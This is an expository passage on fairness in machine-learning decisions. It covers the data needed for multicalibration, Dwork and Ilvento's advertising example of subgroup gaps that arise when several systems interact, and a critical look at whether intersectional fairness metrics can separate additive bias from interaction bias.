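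Predicting several related quantities at once can require far more data. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study properties that build on one another, such as the mean and the variance of an outcome. For k ≥ 2 such properties, multicalibration takes about 1/ε^(k+2) examples to reach an error of ε, so at an error of 0.1 each additional property multiplies that number by ten. They don't analyse label sets, whose probabilities may be easier to calibrate because each one can be estimated without the others.

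### Groups that are missing from the data

These guarantees cover only groups that the available data can identify. Dwork and Ilvento show how such guarantees can fail when several systems interact. In a version of their advertising example, the seller of household goods bids heavily for new mothers. The job advertiser notices that its ads reach too few women and responds by bidding more for women in general.

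Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, 40 of whom are new mothers, and the household seller always outbids the job advertiser for the mothers. If the job advertiser bids on 60% of everyone, its ad reaches 60 men and 36 women. If it then bids on every woman, the ad reaches all 60 women who aren't new mothers. Now 60% of men and 60% of women see the ad, but still no new mother does, while new fathers may see it as often as other men.

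The job advertiser can't find this gap by checking subgroups if its data don't include parental status, which employers may not be allowed to collect. Distributional parity has the same limitation, since it equalises outputs only between groups chosen in advance. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that the check has to include any subgroups that the other systems in the combination target. The advertising platform is probably best placed to do this because it sees everyone's bids.

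### Whether the metrics detect intersectional discrimination

Even when the data identify every subgroup, a gap between subgroups can have different causes. Bias against women and bias against Black people can add up for Black women, or Black women can face a bias that neither attribute explains by itself. The distinction can matter in court because EU and US law often recognises an intersectional claim only if the claimant can split it into separate grounds.

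Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, a paper from the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, tested whether common metrics can tell these causes apart. They measured the part that doesn't add up with the interaction

P₁₁ − P₁₀ − P₀₁ + P₀₀,

where P₁₁ is the rate for people with both attributes, P₁₀ and P₀₁ are the rates for people with only one, and P₀₀ is the rate for everyone else. In the forum's table of Muslim and Christian men and women, the interaction is 20 − 10 − 10 + 20 = 20 percentage points for the overall decision and zero for each label. An intersectional effect can therefore arise purely from how a system combines its labels.

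Researchers generated five synthetic datasets of 10,000 loan decisions each. One had no bias, and the others had bias from a single attribute, from two attributes added together, from the interaction between the two, or from both the addition and the interaction. Four metrics, including the size-weighted measure from Kearns and colleagues, were higher for the additive bias than for the interaction. All four also rose steadily when the researchers strengthened either kind of bias, so a high score doesn't show which kind caused it.

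The first finding is less convincing than the second because the two biases weren't matched in strength. The additive dataset used coefficients of 0.85 and 0.90 and the interaction dataset used 2.00, but the interaction affected only people with both attributes, about a quarter of the data. Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 across the datasets and drew each dataset only once, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

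The interaction dataset also doesn't fully match their own definition, which requires each attribute alone to have no effect. If half of the women are Black and lenders approve 30% of Black women and 50% of everyone else, they approve 40% of women and 50% of men, so a check on gender alone would find a gap. Cases such as the forum's table, where every single-attribute gap is zero, would be a stricter test of whether the metrics detect intersectional discrimination. The size-weighted measure detects the gap there, but an auditor would have to compute the interaction separately to learn that neither religion nor gender alone explains it.
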